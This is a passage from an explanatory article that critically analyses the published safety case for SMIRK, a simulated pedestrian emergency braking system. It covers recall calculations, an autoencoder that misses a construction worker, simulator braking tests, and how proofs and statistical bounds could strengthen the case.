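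The 7% miss rate also cannot be converted into a risk without knowing how the misses are distributed across images and people. At 70 km/h, with the half-second delay and braking rate used in earlier examples, SMIRK can take about 21 images of a standing person between the four-second trigger and the moment it has to brake. The miss rate could therefore mean almost no failures if the misses are independent, or failure in one in 14 emergencies if the detector misses the same people in every image.

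### The internal test

The developers' own test included 105,588 images within 80 metres. YOLOv5 found 101,320 pedestrians, missed 173 and produced 444 false positives. Borg and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 96.0%, but they divide by all the images, including those with nobody in them. Dividing by the number of pedestrians gives

101,320 / (101,320 + 173) = 99.83%,

which is the usual definition of recall. By the published method, even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.1%. If more than 7% of the images had shown no pedestrian, no detector could have met the requirement.

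The count of misses is also slightly unclear. SMIRK's definition of a miss excludes people who received only a badly fitting box, but the found and missed pedestrians across the whole test add up exactly to the total number of pedestrians, so the evaluation probably counted those people as missed too.

All 173 misses were within 50 metres, and the detector found all of the roughly 43,000 pedestrians between 50 and 80 metres, even though detectors usually have more trouble with distant people. Of the 191 misses at any distance, 169 involved a person whose box touched the edge of the image, where YOLOv5 found only 78% of people. The camera's angle of view is 45 degrees, so someone 10 metres ahead reaches the edge of the image about four metres to the side. They could still walk into the path of a car travelling at 10 km/h, though a faster car would usually have passed before they reached it.

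The false positives exceeded their limit. In development, where the only shape was a cylinder, the score threshold had kept them to about one per thousand images, but spheres and cones raised the rate to 4.2 per thousand. The autoencoder then rejected every shape and reduced the false positives from 444 to 13. The remaining 13 were all badly fitting boxes around real people. The autoencoder also caused 20 more misses, which seemed a very good trade-off.

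### The rejected construction worker

Engineers who had not helped develop the network carried out the verification. The table shows the results with the autoencoder switched on. The first two rows give rates per pedestrian, recalculated from the published counts.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
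| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| Largest position error within 80 m | 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it met the five-image rule only in the looser form they tested. It failed on 2.3% of sequences, more than the 1% the written requirement allows.

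The autoencoder's trade-off was much worse this time. It reduced the false positives from 330 to 23 but increased the misses from 210 to 2,972, adding nine misses for every false positive it removed. Men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, and the only man in the verification images is the construction worker. The autoencoder had learned from three people in casual or business clothes, so it probably rejected him because of his clothing.

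All the additional misses are within 50 metres. Since every figure goes through the same scenarios, the construction worker should account for about a third of the 87,012 pedestrians in that range, or 29,000. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of those images, above the 7% limit. The average for all three figures is 3.4%, so SMIRK met the requirement overall. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The safety case's log of known errors lists people at the edge of the image, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker.

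Real cars may have a similar weakness. In a study of emergency braking in 2024 and 2025 models, the American motoring organisation AAA notes that such systems may still have trouble with the high-visibility clothing that road workers and first responders wear.

The misses also clustered. If they had been independent from image to image, SMIRK's 1.95% miss rate would have produced two or more misses in only about 0.37% of five-image sequences. The actual share was six times as high.

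### Braking in the simulator

The team then tested the complete system in 25 emergencies with pedestrians. These covered about 1% of the 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, but the team chose them so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It also braked correctly in 25 variations with slightly different numerical values, and never braked for a shape.

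One of the two collisions involved a person only 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and SMIRK reduced the impact speed to 3.1 m/s. In the other, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. The short distance doesn't fully explain why the car barely slowed, because with the delay and braking rate assumed earlier, it would have slowed to about 12 m/s. The published measurements show no delay between the radar's trigger and the braking, so perhaps the radar triggered late.

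Four of the 25 emergencies involved the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. This is weak evidence of reliability, because even with a 9% chance of rejecting him in each emergency, SMIRK would have a 69% chance of braking in all four. Such rejections are probably a greater risk at lower speeds. Below 45 km/h, the four-second trigger means that SMIRK first checks a standing person from less than 50 metres away, where all the autoencoder's additional misses occurred.

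The simulated radar also made the tests easier than real driving. Every person had the same radar signature, and every shape had a single, simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results.

### What proofs and statistics could add

The safety argument and its 34 supporting items are not a mathematical proof, because the evidence about the network comes from tests, which Borg and colleagues considered more mature than formal methods. *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, a web page by AI Sweden, which hosts the images, nevertheless describes them as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. An exhaustive proof for the complete detector is still impractical, but some other parts of the case could benefit from one.

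The braking logic is the easiest target because it consists of ordinary code and simple physics. Suppose a person stands in the road and the radar triggers four seconds before impact. At a speed of v metres per second, the car can wait

4 − 0.5 − v/14 seconds

before braking and still stop in time. At 70 km/h this gives 2.1 seconds, and slower cars have longer. An engineer could therefore prove that the car stops whenever SMIRK accepts a detection within 2.1 seconds of the trigger, as long as the brakes perform as assumed. The 93% requirement could then give way to a more useful one, a limit on how often SMIRK fails to accept a person during those 2.1 seconds. The proof would not cover people who first appear 15 or 20 metres ahead, as in the two collisions.

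A proof could also strengthen the requirement on position. The largest measured error was 12.8 centimetres, so a verifier would only have to show that small image changes add no more than 37 centimetres to it. The proof would probably require a smaller detector than YOLOv5. SMIRK's ODD allows at most one pedestrian, so a network that returns a single box, like those Elboher and colleagues verified, might be enough if it could also indicate when no pedestrian is present.

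The autoencoder may be easier to verify than YOLOv5 because it has only a few layers and, judging by its compression ratio, about 31,000 input values. For a stored image of a person, the verifier would have to prove that the reconstruction error stays below 0.004 under every small change to the pixels. The error is calculated from squared differences, which would make the bounds looser, and the proof would have to assume a fixed box from YOLOv5. The proof also wouldn't help the construction worker, whom the autoencoder rejected in unaltered images.

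Statistical bounds suit the limits on misses, false positives and five-image sequences. SMIRK is unusually well suited to them because it operates in a simulator, from which its makers can draw random test scenarios. Each test should be a whole encounter rather than a single image, since the 152,186 pedestrian images in the verification results come from at most 1,848 scenarios. If SMIRK braked in time in all of 3,000 random encounters, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was at most 0.1%. Repeating this for each of the eight pedestrian figures would take 24,000 simulated encounters and would prevent a good average from hiding poor results for one figure, as happened with the construction worker.

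Meeting the requirement to process ten images a second does not depend on either kind of guarantee about images. The longest measured time was 52 milliseconds, within the 100 available for each image, but engineers would have to repeat the measurement on the car's computer.

Outside the simulator, neither a proof nor a statistical bound can currently support SMIRK's requirements on appearance and on every situation in the ODD. The verification images contain only three people. Even if SMIRK had recognized all three perfectly, it could still have trouble recognizing up to 63% of other people, at 95% confidence. Five grey shapes are an even poorer sample of the animals, bags and road signs a real car would have to ignore. Borg and colleagues describe this shortage of varied negative examples as a particular weakness of simulated data.

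### Beyond the simulator

Gauerhof and colleagues could not meet their requirements with real images. They used JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It has no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians or people with disabilities, and most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. Their detector's log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people over a range of false-positive rates, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They could not test the five-image rule. SMIRK's developers could complete their safety case largely because a simulator can generate whatever images are required.

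Even so, the safety case relies on an assumption by RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, that the surrounding development meets ISO 26262. RISE provides no safety assurance for external tools and forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle. According to Borg and colleagues, the industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project had to remove most traces of who contributed what.

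Later researchers have mainly reused SMIRK's data. Gu and colleagues judged that the data did not represent city crossings well enough because it never shows more than one pedestrian. Their extension, MoreSMIRK, has 104 sequences with up to three people crossing from each side. They use it as a reference for classifying real crossings, so it does not extend SMIRK's safety case to groups of pedestrians.

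Crash data can reveal failures that a simulator leaves out. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) found in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash* that the real-world performance of emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists differs greatly from its expected potential. They consider the protection it currently provides insufficient at today's speed limits.
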